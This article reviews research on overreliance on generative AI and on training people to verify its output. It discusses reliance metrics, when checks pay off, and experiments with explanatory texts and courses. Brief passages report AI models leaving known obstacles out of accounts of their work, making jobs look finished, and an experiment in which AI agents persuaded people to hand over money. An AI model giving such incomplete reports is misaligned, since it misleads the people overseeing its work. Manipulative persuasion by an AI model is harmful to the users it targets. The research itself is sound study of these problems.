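# Training people to check the output of generative AI

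## What overreliance is and when checking is worth the effort

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. The most common kind is the language model, which is trained to predict text and which people use through chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools. These systems are usually right but sometimes wrong, and many users accept right and wrong answers without telling them apart. Researchers call accepting wrong output overreliance. Schools, hospitals and companies try to reduce it through tutorials, onboarding for new staff and courses in AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to use and judge them.

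*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. More than half reported mistakes at work as a result. Verifying an output means checking it against something else, such as a source, a test or one's own solution. Nobody can verify everything, so a course designer has to know when skipping the check is a problem and when it sensibly saves time.

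### Why wrong answers read like right ones

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It answers a question by predicting one token at a time, each based on the question and what it has written so far. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and many products let it search the web or run code before replying. The model produces true and false sentences by the same token-by-token process.

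Language models learn some things from their training text far better than others. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times in that text, but a minor official's birthday may appear there once or never, and no pattern would let a model work it out. According to *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of OpenAI research, misspellings tend to diminish as models grow, while errors about arbitrary and rarely mentioned facts can persist. A model asked for that birthday can therefore write a fluent sentence with a plausible but wrong date, and nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Training on human approval may make matters worse, because the errors that survive it will resemble the ones people fail to spot (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

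One mistake can also shape a whole answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes an expert who asked a question-answering system about "BVI noise", the sound made when a helicopter blade meets a vortex shed by another blade. The system expanded the acronym as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and then discussed the wrong class of sound source. A reader from outside the field would have found the explanation coherent and had no reason to question it.

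The output of older decision aids was easier to judge. A cockpit alarm sounds or stays silent, a credit score falls somewhere on a known scale, and the maker can usually state how often each is wrong. Language models write fluently, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, note that users mistake fluency and length for accuracy. The output is also open-ended. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, point out that a student drafting an essay with a chatbot has no single recommendation to accept or reject, and no signal of correctness to compare it with. The student keeps half a paragraph, rewrites the rest and asks again. Finally, the output has a high verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to find out whether it is right. A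 page of new prose may contain thirty claims, each with its own source to find, and the model needs only seconds to write the next page.

### What the errors look like in late 2026

Errors on short questions have become much rarer. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing models from 2024 and 2025, 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Errors have continued to fall. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), seven models tested on stroke care in October 2025 produced 19 hallucinations in total, nine of them from OpenAI's o3. Nine models tested in June 2026 produced six in total, and four of those models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1) made no error of any type that the testers counted.

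Long documents look worse partly because they contain more statements that could be wrong. If each of 40 statements has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about a third of such documents contain at least one error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate in *One note in three* when they ran the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one failure that a panel of AI reviewers upheld after being told to refute it if they defensibly could. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes for telephone consultations.

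That figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues kept the model and evidence fixed but replaced the strict review instruction with a lenient one, the share of candidate errors that the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. An error rate is therefore of little use to trainees unless the trainer also explains the standard behind it.

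Many of the remaining errors are omissions. They make up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier human audits of AI scribes. Fox and colleagues put them at 23.1% and argue that differences in review standard could account for a gap of that size. Even at the lower figure, omissions deserve attention because they leave no text to point at and so are hard to see. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), gave AI checkers pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a single known error, and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would score 0.5. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Doctors seem to do poorly on both kinds of error. In a separate study that the paper cites, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the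 planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as outright errors.

Coding assistants show a related pattern. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of answers to programmers' questions, the models that hallucinated least, apart from the top-scoring Grok 4, lost most of their points for leaving information out. Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem on longer jobs. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the two models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, which makes the job look finished to the reader. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports early testers' complaints that tasks ended too soon, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while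 misreading what the user wanted. A fact-check would not catch a task that ended too soon or a misread request, since every sentence in the output may be true.

Errors also cluster in odd places, and those places change. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), every leading model scored 100% on a set of 43 rule-application scenarios. On 20 harder ones built around exceptions to exceptions, Claude Opus 4.7 failed two, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one each. Several earlier results did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompts, although no developer had announced a new version. What a user has learned from experience about where a model goes wrong may therefore be out of date.

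### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with its output. Hossain and Nawmi trace the distinction to a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See on automation. It matters for training because a person's reliance on a system may not match their trust in it. Of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 82% knew about hallucinations and 31% described a significant loss of trust, but neither figure measures what those people would do with a wrong answer.

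Liu and colleagues observed overreliance directly. They gave 77 participants a chatbot and asked them to complete a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted errors in the chatbot's answers, then looked for those errors in the work participants handed in. Some of the participants who relied most heavily on the chatbot hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but adopted the statement anyway. A course could lower people's trust in AI, as measured by a questionnaire, without changing this behaviour.

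The measures of reliance come from research on automation. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is depending on automation despite its errors, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. The current terms are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct outputs that the user rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as requiring both the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the readiness to act on the difference. Discrimination is that ability alone, apart from any general tendency to accept or reject advice.

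Some experimenters score overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. The scheme counts overreliance only when someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it yields no information when the first answer and the advice agree. It also requires people to answer before they consult the AI, which few chatbot users do.

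With the simpler rates, a small example shows how a training result can mislead. An AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Before training, trainees A and B each accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. They then take different courses. Afterwards, trainee A accepts 60 right and 12 wrong answers, and trainee B accepts 76 right and 8 wrong.

| | Before training | Trainee A | Trainee B |
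|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 80 right answers | 76 | 60 | 76 |
| Accepts, of 20 wrong answers | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Override rate | 8% | 28% | 16% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 80 | 68 | 88 |
| d' | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.90 |

A now makes the correct decision 68 times in 100, but would have made it 80 times by accepting every answer without reading it. An evaluator who tracked only overreliance would still report that both courses worked, and one who tracked the override rate, the share of AI answers that a user rejects, would prefer A's course.

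The index d' in the last row ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise. Imagine that each answer leaves the user with an impression of how right it seems. Right answers seem more right on average, the two sets of impressions overlap, and the user accepts whatever clears some bar. Then d' is the distance between the two averages, in units of their spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for this case reads

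d' = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 95% becomes 1.645. Before training, d' is z(0.95) − z(0.80), or 1.645 − 0.842, which is 0.80. For A it is 0.674 − 0.253 = 0.42, and for B it is 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.90. A score of zero would mean that the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

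The criterion, which is separate from d', is how convincing an answer must seem before a person accepts it. Telling people to be careful makes their criterion stricter, so they accept fewer answers, including right ones. A has become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If A's criterion had become stricter with no change in d' until A accepted only 75% of right answers, A would have accepted about 45% of wrong ones, but A accepted 60%. These results don't establish that the course damaged A's judgement, because with 20 wrong answers per person each d' value has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. B's d' rose by 1.1, about twice the standard error of the difference, but even that gain would need to be confirmed in a group of trainees.

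*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the loss in AI-assisted decisions into a part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom and a part that comes from failing to recognise when to follow it. Someone with the first problem may only need an accurate figure for how often the system is right, while the second takes practice, knowledge of the subject or a better way of checking. Overall accuracy may not show which problem an intervention has changed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people who rated material with and without AI help. With help, the raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

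### When a check pays for itself

A user could earn a high d' through good judgement or through hours in the library, and the index is the same either way. Deciding whether to check an answer requires some account of time. Suppose the answer is wrong with probability p, and a check would find the error with probability d (an ordinary probability, unrelated to d'). A missed error costs L, and the check costs c. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the user pays c for certain and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, from the errors that the check misses. The check saves more than it costs when

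p × d × L > c

If a missed error in a report means two hours of rework, L is 120 minutes. With p at 5% and d at 80%, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes. It is worth about 19 minutes if p is 20%, roughly the GPT-4o figure, and about one minute if p is 1%.

The formula simplifies each of its terms. The relevant p is the one for the kind of question being asked, which may be far from the model's average, as the rule problems with many exceptions show. A few checks at the start of an unfamiliar task are worth more than the formula suggests, because they help the user estimate p. The 80% for d is generous, since physicians caught only about 30% of planted errors, and at that rate the 4.8 minutes shrink to 1.8. A check can also lead the user to reject a right answer, a possibility the formula leaves out. The loss often falls on someone else. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note without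 reading it saves minutes, while the patient bears most of the risk, so people who count only their own time will check too little.

Some users already reason roughly this way. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of participants described adjusting their trust to the stakes, and one of them wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". This is a sound way to judge L. It also means that the 66% of employees who do not verify are not all making a mistake, although the work errors that many of them report suggest that a good number are. Experimenters have studied the other side of the inequality by making checks easier or harder and observing what people accept.

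As models improve, checking any one answer becomes less worthwhile, and a rule such as "always verify" becomes bad advice for routine work. If an answer has a 1% chance of containing an error and a check has an 80% chance of catching it, a five-minute check is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than about ten hours. Trainees who notice this will stop following the rule, and may well stop checking important answers too.

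But better accuracy does not make oversight easy. Human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so d is likely to fall along with p. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can rise. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. Higher volume can increase harm even when the error rate falls. If AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. People also now give AI whole projects where they once asked single questions, which increases L.

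Training can make checks quicker, make them more effective, or help people choose which outputs to check, and these effects need to be measured separately. It can't change how often the model errs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays of the steps that an AI agent had taken. With the usual long display, participants missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In the rule's terms, c fell and d stayed the same. The quicker checks are a gain, but participants also became more confident, which is a worry because they were not meaningfully more accurate.

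For omissions, d probably depends on what the checker does before reading. The AI checkers in the clinical-notes study did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, although the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the flawed notes. The study did not show that this routine helps people, but an obvious thing to try is writing down what a complete answer must contain before reading it. Experts in the study behind the "BVI noise" example found further errors when they had a list of error types.

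General suspicion does more harm as errors become rarer. If one answer in 100 is wrong, someone with trainee A's habits rejects about 25 right answers for every 100 received, and still accepts the wrong one more often than not. Even B would reject about eight right answers for every wrong one, so B should check a doubtful answer before discarding it. Course material needs updating too. A trainee who learned when GPT-4o was current that one answer in five contains a serious error, and who still believes it, would spend up to 19 minutes on a check that may now be worth one minute.

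## Explaining how language models work and fail

The cheapest training is a short text or video that people read or watch once before they start work. It typically explains that a language model writes by predicting the next word, shows some of the model's errors, and gives advice on phrasing requests and looking for sources. Sending it to ten thousand people costs an employer little more than sending it to ten, so even a small gain would be worthwhile.

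The case for such texts rests on the theory that many users overrely on chatbots because they think chatbots look facts up. Once users learn how chatbots generate text, they should stop treating fluent prose as a sign of truth and start checking it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) gives a more general version, in which higher AI literacy doesn't change how much students use AI but leads them to verify more. Some observational evidence is consistent with this theory. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". But clinicians who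 know machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and agreeing with a correct recommendation is not overreliance.

The theory also leaves out several difficulties. Someone who knows that any sentence may be false still has to work out which ones are, have a way to check them, and know the subject well enough for the check to succeed. All of these difficulties arose when Puppart and Aru tested a text on school pupils.

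### A four-minute text for Estonian pupils

Puppart and Aru invited 72 Estonian schools to take part in October 2024, and ten did. The analysis covers 36 final-year pupils, aged 18 or 19. Seventeen of them, chosen at random, read a brief introduction to ChatGPT, which took 0.9 minutes on average. The other 19 read the same introduction and then a longer explanation, which took 4.3 minutes on average in total.

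The explanation began with the incomplete sentence "The dog is ___", which is more likely to end with "furry" than "bottle". It then described ChatGPT as an extremely large statistical model that makes the same kind of prediction and does not think as people do. It also included advice on writing prompts and screenshots of real errors, including one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. Readers were warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and that its mistakes are hard to predict. The explanation ended by advising them to ask the same question several times in different words, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts in other sources.

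All the pupils then worked through eight logic and arithmetic puzzles from a contest for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they rejected it, they chose from the four remaining answers.

Reading the explanation did not detectably reduce pupils' acceptance of wrong answers. Those who had read it accepted 48.7%, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). But it appears to have made them reject more right answers (36.8%, compared with 19.1%), a significant difference (p = 0.025).

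The evidence for the first half of that verdict is weak. Each pupil saw only four wrong answers, pupils differed widely, and each group had fewer than 20 pupils. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The data are therefore consistent with the text cutting overreliance nearly in half or making it worse. The result can't show that the text had no effect, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. Puppart and Aru ask for larger experiments but add that the effect would probably not be large, a prediction the interval is too wide to support.

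The evidence for the rise in underreliance is stronger, although its interval is also wide (from about 2 to 33 points) and it is one of several outcomes that Puppart and Aru tested. The rise matters because suspicion does more harm when errors are rarer, and half of the advice in the experiment was wrong. If the pupils had behaved the same way with a model that gave five wrong answers in every 100, those who had read the explanation would have rejected about 35 right answers, compared with 18 in the control group. They would have caught 2.6 of the five wrong answers, compared with 2.2.

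Treating each group's average rates as one person's gives a rough estimate of discrimination, with a d' of 0.73 in the control group and 0.37 among the pupils who read the explanation. Puppart and Aru did not think the text had simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced overreliance as well. But overreliance did fall, by seven points. If discrimination had stayed at 0.73 while pupils became more suspicious, they would have accepted about 35% of the wrong answers, a fall of 21 points. A fall of that size is inside the confidence interval, so suspicion alone remains a possible explanation.

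### Why the warning did not help pupils choose

The text listed mathematical and logical reasoning among ChatGPT's weaknesses, and all eight puzzles tested one or both. The warning therefore gave pupils as much reason to doubt the four right answers as the four wrong ones. The other warning, that errors turn up unpredictably, didn't help pupils tell them apart either.

Pupils could not use the tips either. They were looking at a fixed screenshot, so they could not ask GPT-4o again. Its reasoning was already on the page, and no website would list the answer to a puzzle about Eerika's hugs. Pupils could check the answer only by solving the puzzle themselves, and the results for the four wrong answers show how well they did.

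| Puzzle | Flaw in GPT-4o's solution | Pupils who accepted it | Rejected it, then chose another wrong answer | Rejected it and found the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs at a meeting | Eerika hugged nobody, although Tiina had hugged all four others | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Four girls' ages | One girl is 6, an age not on the list | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| Two wrong clocks | A clock thought to be fast shows 11:55 at what its owner believes is noon | 18 | 17 | 1 |
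| Broken scales | One object weighs minus 200 grams | 19 | 15 | 2 |

Pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times and then found the right answer in 22 of those cases (32%). Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. Some who rejected the advice probably saw that something was wrong but couldn't correct it, which is still useful if they can ask a teacher or colleague. But more than half of the pupils accepted an answer whose working gave an object a negative weight. They could have caught that by reading the working and thinking about it, without knowing anything about language models.

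Pupils who had read the explanation did not spend longer deciding whether to use the advice. They took 1.56 minutes on average, and the others took 1.64. Puppart and Aru link overreliance to fast thinking, because pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them. However, pupils who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them, so a text that only slowed people down might also lead them to reject more right answers.

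Two features of the design may have biased the results, in opposite directions. A pupil who wanted to check a right answer by working the puzzle out on the next screen had to say no first, and so counted as underreliant. The explanation may have made pupils keener to work things out for themselves, in which case part of the "harm" is the behaviour the text was meant to encourage. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the explanation, roughly a fifth of those who received it. Pupils who rush through a text probably rush through puzzles too, so excluding them from only one group favours the text. The exclusion also makes the results less applicable to employers, who cannot leave out staff who skim the text.

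### Why earlier texts did better

Older experiments had been more encouraging. Puppart and Aru report that a five-minute text tested by Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a machine learning model under covariate shift, when the model is used on cases unlike its training data. Puppart and Aru report that a short text warning that the model is less accurate on such cases significantly reduced overreliance.

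The studies used different samples and AI systems. Morrill and Noetel studied university students. Puppart and Aru say that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already use every day. The results may also disagree less than the titles suggest, because an interval that includes a 27-point fall in overreliance doesn't contradict earlier reports of a fall. The results do conflict on underreliance, which fell in Morrill and Noetel's study and rose in Estonia.

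For someone writing an explanatory text, the most useful difference is in what the warnings covered. Chiang and Yin's participants learned about one condition under which the model gets worse. A reader can check whether a case meets that condition and become stricter only about unfamiliar cases. The Estonian pupils' warning applied to everything in front of them. A warning improves discrimination (d') only if it applies to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

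Such conditions are harder to find for language models. One is the rarity of a fact, and a reader can often tell whether a question asks for something obscure. No one seems to have run an experiment comparing a text based on a specific condition like this with a more general text.

### What the mechanism adds

Puppart and Aru's text mixed an account of how ChatGPT works with examples of its errors, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *From Use to Oversight*. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter using one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and the other half watched a nine-minute video with the same instructions plus an explanation of how the system produces its suggestions. The experimenters had planted a spelling or grammar error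 in two of every five suggestions.

The people who had learned how the system works understood it better, as measured by a short quiz. But they also handed in letters with more errors per word (a moderate effect, d = 0.67) and accepted more of the faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and a pilot with eight people had supported their prediction. In the pilot, 11% of accepted suggestions contained errors after the longer video, compared with 22% after the shorter one. That result did not hold in the main study, which is a good reason not to base a course on a pilot.

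The researchers tentatively suggest that understanding a system makes people feel at home with it and so less watchful. The participants who had seen the longer video did rate the assistant easier to use. Other explanations are possible. Only 42% of that group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other. The researchers found no sign that this mattered, but 48 people are too few to rule it out. The video also explained where suggestions come from but not how they go wrong. Most participants noticed the errors anyway, though some seem to have left them in.

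A larger experiment found a small, unusual benefit. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models generate text. Then 604 people answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers and a paragraph of advice written by GPT-4o. Half of the paragraphs were wrong. Half of the correct paragraphs and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving at a sunken city is possible and also completely banned.

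The videos had no measurable effect on how often people agreed with the advice overall. People agreed 75.8% of the time without a video and 75.1% after the machine video. But the machine video made people modestly more sensitive to contradictions. They followed self-contradictory advice 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all groups, though this was still most of the time. Noticing contradictions could not improve their scores, because right answers were as likely as wrong ones to contradict themselves. In ordinary use, a contradiction is easy to notice and a good reason to look further. The same habit might have helped the Estonian pupils who accepted a weight of minus 200 grams.

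*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested adding an explanation of how language models work to warnings about their risks. Some of the 500 American adults in the study saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The others read a series of cards, each with a risk, an example of a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. Before these, some of that second group read cards on how the models work, for instance that they generate text by probability and often cannot trace a claim to its source.

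The risk cards reduced trust, from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards written specifically about health reduced it further. The mechanism cards made no significant difference. Overall, neither kind of card made people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Confidence rose only among those who had already done well on a two-question quiz about AI. Because participants weren't given right or wrong answers to accept, the experiment can't show whether anyone's decisions improved. One would also expect the Estonian pupils to trust AI less without having a better idea of when to trust it.

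After reading the cards, many people wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Others judged the cards against their own experience. One objected that "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". Another, who had read that models cannot trace their sources well, pointed out that they "will tell me the source sometimes". Readers who notice an outdated claim in a training text have a reason to ignore the rest of it.

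### Training as if one were the model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people take the place of a language model through three stages of its training. In pretraining, participants pick the next word from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. In supervised fine-tuning, they learn to answer questions by imitating example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare two acceptable replies and pick the one that would earn the higher reward. After every choice, their score changes and a short note explains the concept behind it. Participants can also ask an AI tutor questions.

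Fan and colleagues randomly assigned people to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and 274 remained in the analysis. The tutorial group scored 55.2 out of 70 on a questionnaire where people rated their own AI literacy, and the video group scored 51.4. The Estonian pupils also reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they did no better with its advice.

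After a questionnaire, Fan and colleagues had every participant talk to an AI agent that tried to get a donation for a children's charity, get money for no stated purpose, or influence the choice of a hotel. People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = 0.045). If half of an untrained group were persuaded, that would mean about 37% of a trained group would be. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, where 1 means no effect, so the true effect could be considerably larger or close to nothing.

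The gain in AI literacy does not explain the result. People who scored higher on the questionnaire were no harder to persuade, and trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. The tutorial also taught people about persuasion, such as how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details, and these lessons may explain the result. Testing this would require comparing the tutorial with a version that leaves them out.

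Whether LLMimic makes people check answers is still unknown. The agents in the experiment made pitches, not answers that could be marked right or wrong, so the experiment could not measure rates of overreliance or underreliance. Persuasion fell in the charity and hotel scenarios as well as the malicious one, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people resist good requests as well as bad ones. One person who had taken the tutorial paid the malicious agent because "The model says I can be refunded if it doesn't work out", and seems to have accepted this factual claim without checking it.

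### Writing a text that might work

These experiments support a few design choices, though none has tested them together. An explanatory text should describe a condition that separates riskier outputs from safer ones in the reader's own work, because a warning that applies to everything doesn't help readers judge a particular answer. It should also cover what the model does well, as Puppart and Aru recommend in light of their result. A figure for how often the model is right on the reader's kind of task would do this better than praise.

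The mechanism is worth explaining where it supports a condition of that sort. Next-word prediction, for instance, helps readers see why obscure details need more checking than well-known ones. Rismani and colleagues' result gives some reason to keep any account of model training short.

Every warning needs an action that the reader can carry out with the tools at hand. "Verify facts" was sound advice and useless to a pupil with a puzzle and a screenshot. For staff who answer customers from a policy manual, the core of a text could be as brief as this:

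> The assistant was trained on thousands of ordinary refund cases and very few unusual ones, but its replies sound equally confident about both. You can expect it to be right about ordinary refunds. If a reply mentions an exception, a deadline or an amount, find the sentence in the manual that supports it before you send the reply. If you can't find one, ask your supervisor. You don't need to check greetings or wording.

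This wording is only an illustration. It would need a trial, and its refund cases would need to come from the company's own records. Its last sentence matters as much as the others, because letting people skip some checks leaves them time for the rest.

Zhou and colleagues point out that people with health questions often lack the knowledge to verify an answer, so it may be more useful for them to decide whether to ask a chatbot at all. Ayre, Taba and colleagues built their training around that decision in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*. They tested a short animation and a set of images with Australian adults without a university education, and mainly measured whether people intended to ask ChatGPT lower-risk and higher-risk health questions. People may not act on their intentions, but the training's aim suits those who could not judge the answer.

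Examples of errors go out of date just as error rates do, and current models would easily solve most of the puzzles that GPT-4o failed in 2024. An author should test each example on the current version of the tool that readers use, record the date of the test, and replace the example when the tool stops making the mistake.

Reading is also a weak way to learn. In *ActiveAI*, Xiao, Tseng and colleagues (2024) put AI-literacy modules online for secondary schools, including one on spotting hallucinations in news summaries. Pupils' test scores rose significantly on four of seven learning objectives, all of which had interactive activities, and gains were smaller on the objectives that relied on passive reading. The study compared different topics and had no control group, so the topics themselves may explain part of the difference. Clerc and colleagues (2026) combined explanation with practice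 in a two-hour French school workshop, which also had better results than the Estonian text.

None of these experiments on language models has shown that a short text makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so designers should not expect it to. A short text can easily lower people's trust or raise their self-rated knowledge, but they may also reject more right answers. There is also little reason to expect the effects to last. Puppart and Aru, Rismani, Chen, Zhou and Fan and their colleagues all measured them minutes after people had read or watched the material, when any warning should be at its strongest.

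## Onboarding and longer courses for professionals

A short text may be too brief to change how people work, and pupils who can't solve a puzzle have little to check an answer against. Employers and professional schools can require longer training, from half an hour of onboarding to a course lasting weeks. Their trainees also know the subject, so they are more likely to find an error when they look for one. Researchers have followed management consultants, doctors and university teachers after such training, but only the study of consultants compared people who had both the tool and the training with people who had only the tool.

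### Half an hour of training for consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran with researchers from Harvard and other business schools. In May and June 2023, 758 of the firm's junior consultants took part. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side.

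The experimenters randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, one could use GPT-4 (the strongest model then available), and one could use GPT-4 after a training session described as an "overview" of prompting. Performance affected their annual bonuses, so they had reason to take the work seriously.

About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market, from first ideas to press release. The experimenters had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. The other 373 advised the head of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial data, which looked complete, and notes from interviews with company insiders, which contained details that changed the answer. The experimenters had designed this case to be hard enough that GPT-4 would get it wrong at the first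 attempt.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview | p-value, GPT-4 with and without overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy case: chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% | 0.08–0.10 |
| Strategy case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 | 0.02 or less |
| Strategy case: coherence of the advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | about 0.10 |
| Shoe project: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Shoe project: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% | 0.22–0.28 |

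The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the overview had no effect, and it varies slightly with the statistical adjustments.

Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% solved the strategy case. Using GPT-4 led some of the other consultants to miss an answer they would have found on their own. Graders who did not know which brand was right ranked the three groups' advice for coherence, and the order was the exact reverse of the order for accuracy. A manager who judged the memos by how well they read would therefore have rated the least accurate group highest.

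The drop from 84% to 60% is far too large to be chance. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain. Of the 125 trained consultants, 75 chose the right brand, compared with 84 of the 119 who had GPT-4 without training. The difference of about 11 points is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 22 points worse with training to one point better. The experiment doesn't establish that the overview did harm, but it makes any worthwhile benefit on this task unlikely.

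Trained consultants finished the case 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants who had no AI, but were 24 percentage points less likely to be right. By the same calculation used to decide whether a check is worth the time, this trade is worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation does less harm than losing about 47 minutes. Wrong advice on where a company should invest its money does much more harm than that.

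On the shoe project, the overview added only about 0.2 points to quality, on top of the 1.3 that GPT-4 added by itself. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI*, the firm's own account of the experiment, reports that a submission's quality dropped about 17 percentile points for every 10% by which it diverged from GPT-4's draft. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a course teaching people to distrust and rewrite everything would have made their work on the shoe project worse.

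### Did the training make consultants overconfident?

According to BCG, the overview took about 30 minutes. Consultants heard about good ways to use GPT-4, saw an example, and then tried the advice on the task they had just completed without AI. Those about to do the strategy case also saw GPT-4 fail at a piece of reasoning, and their trainers warned them not to rely on it heavily for problem-solving.

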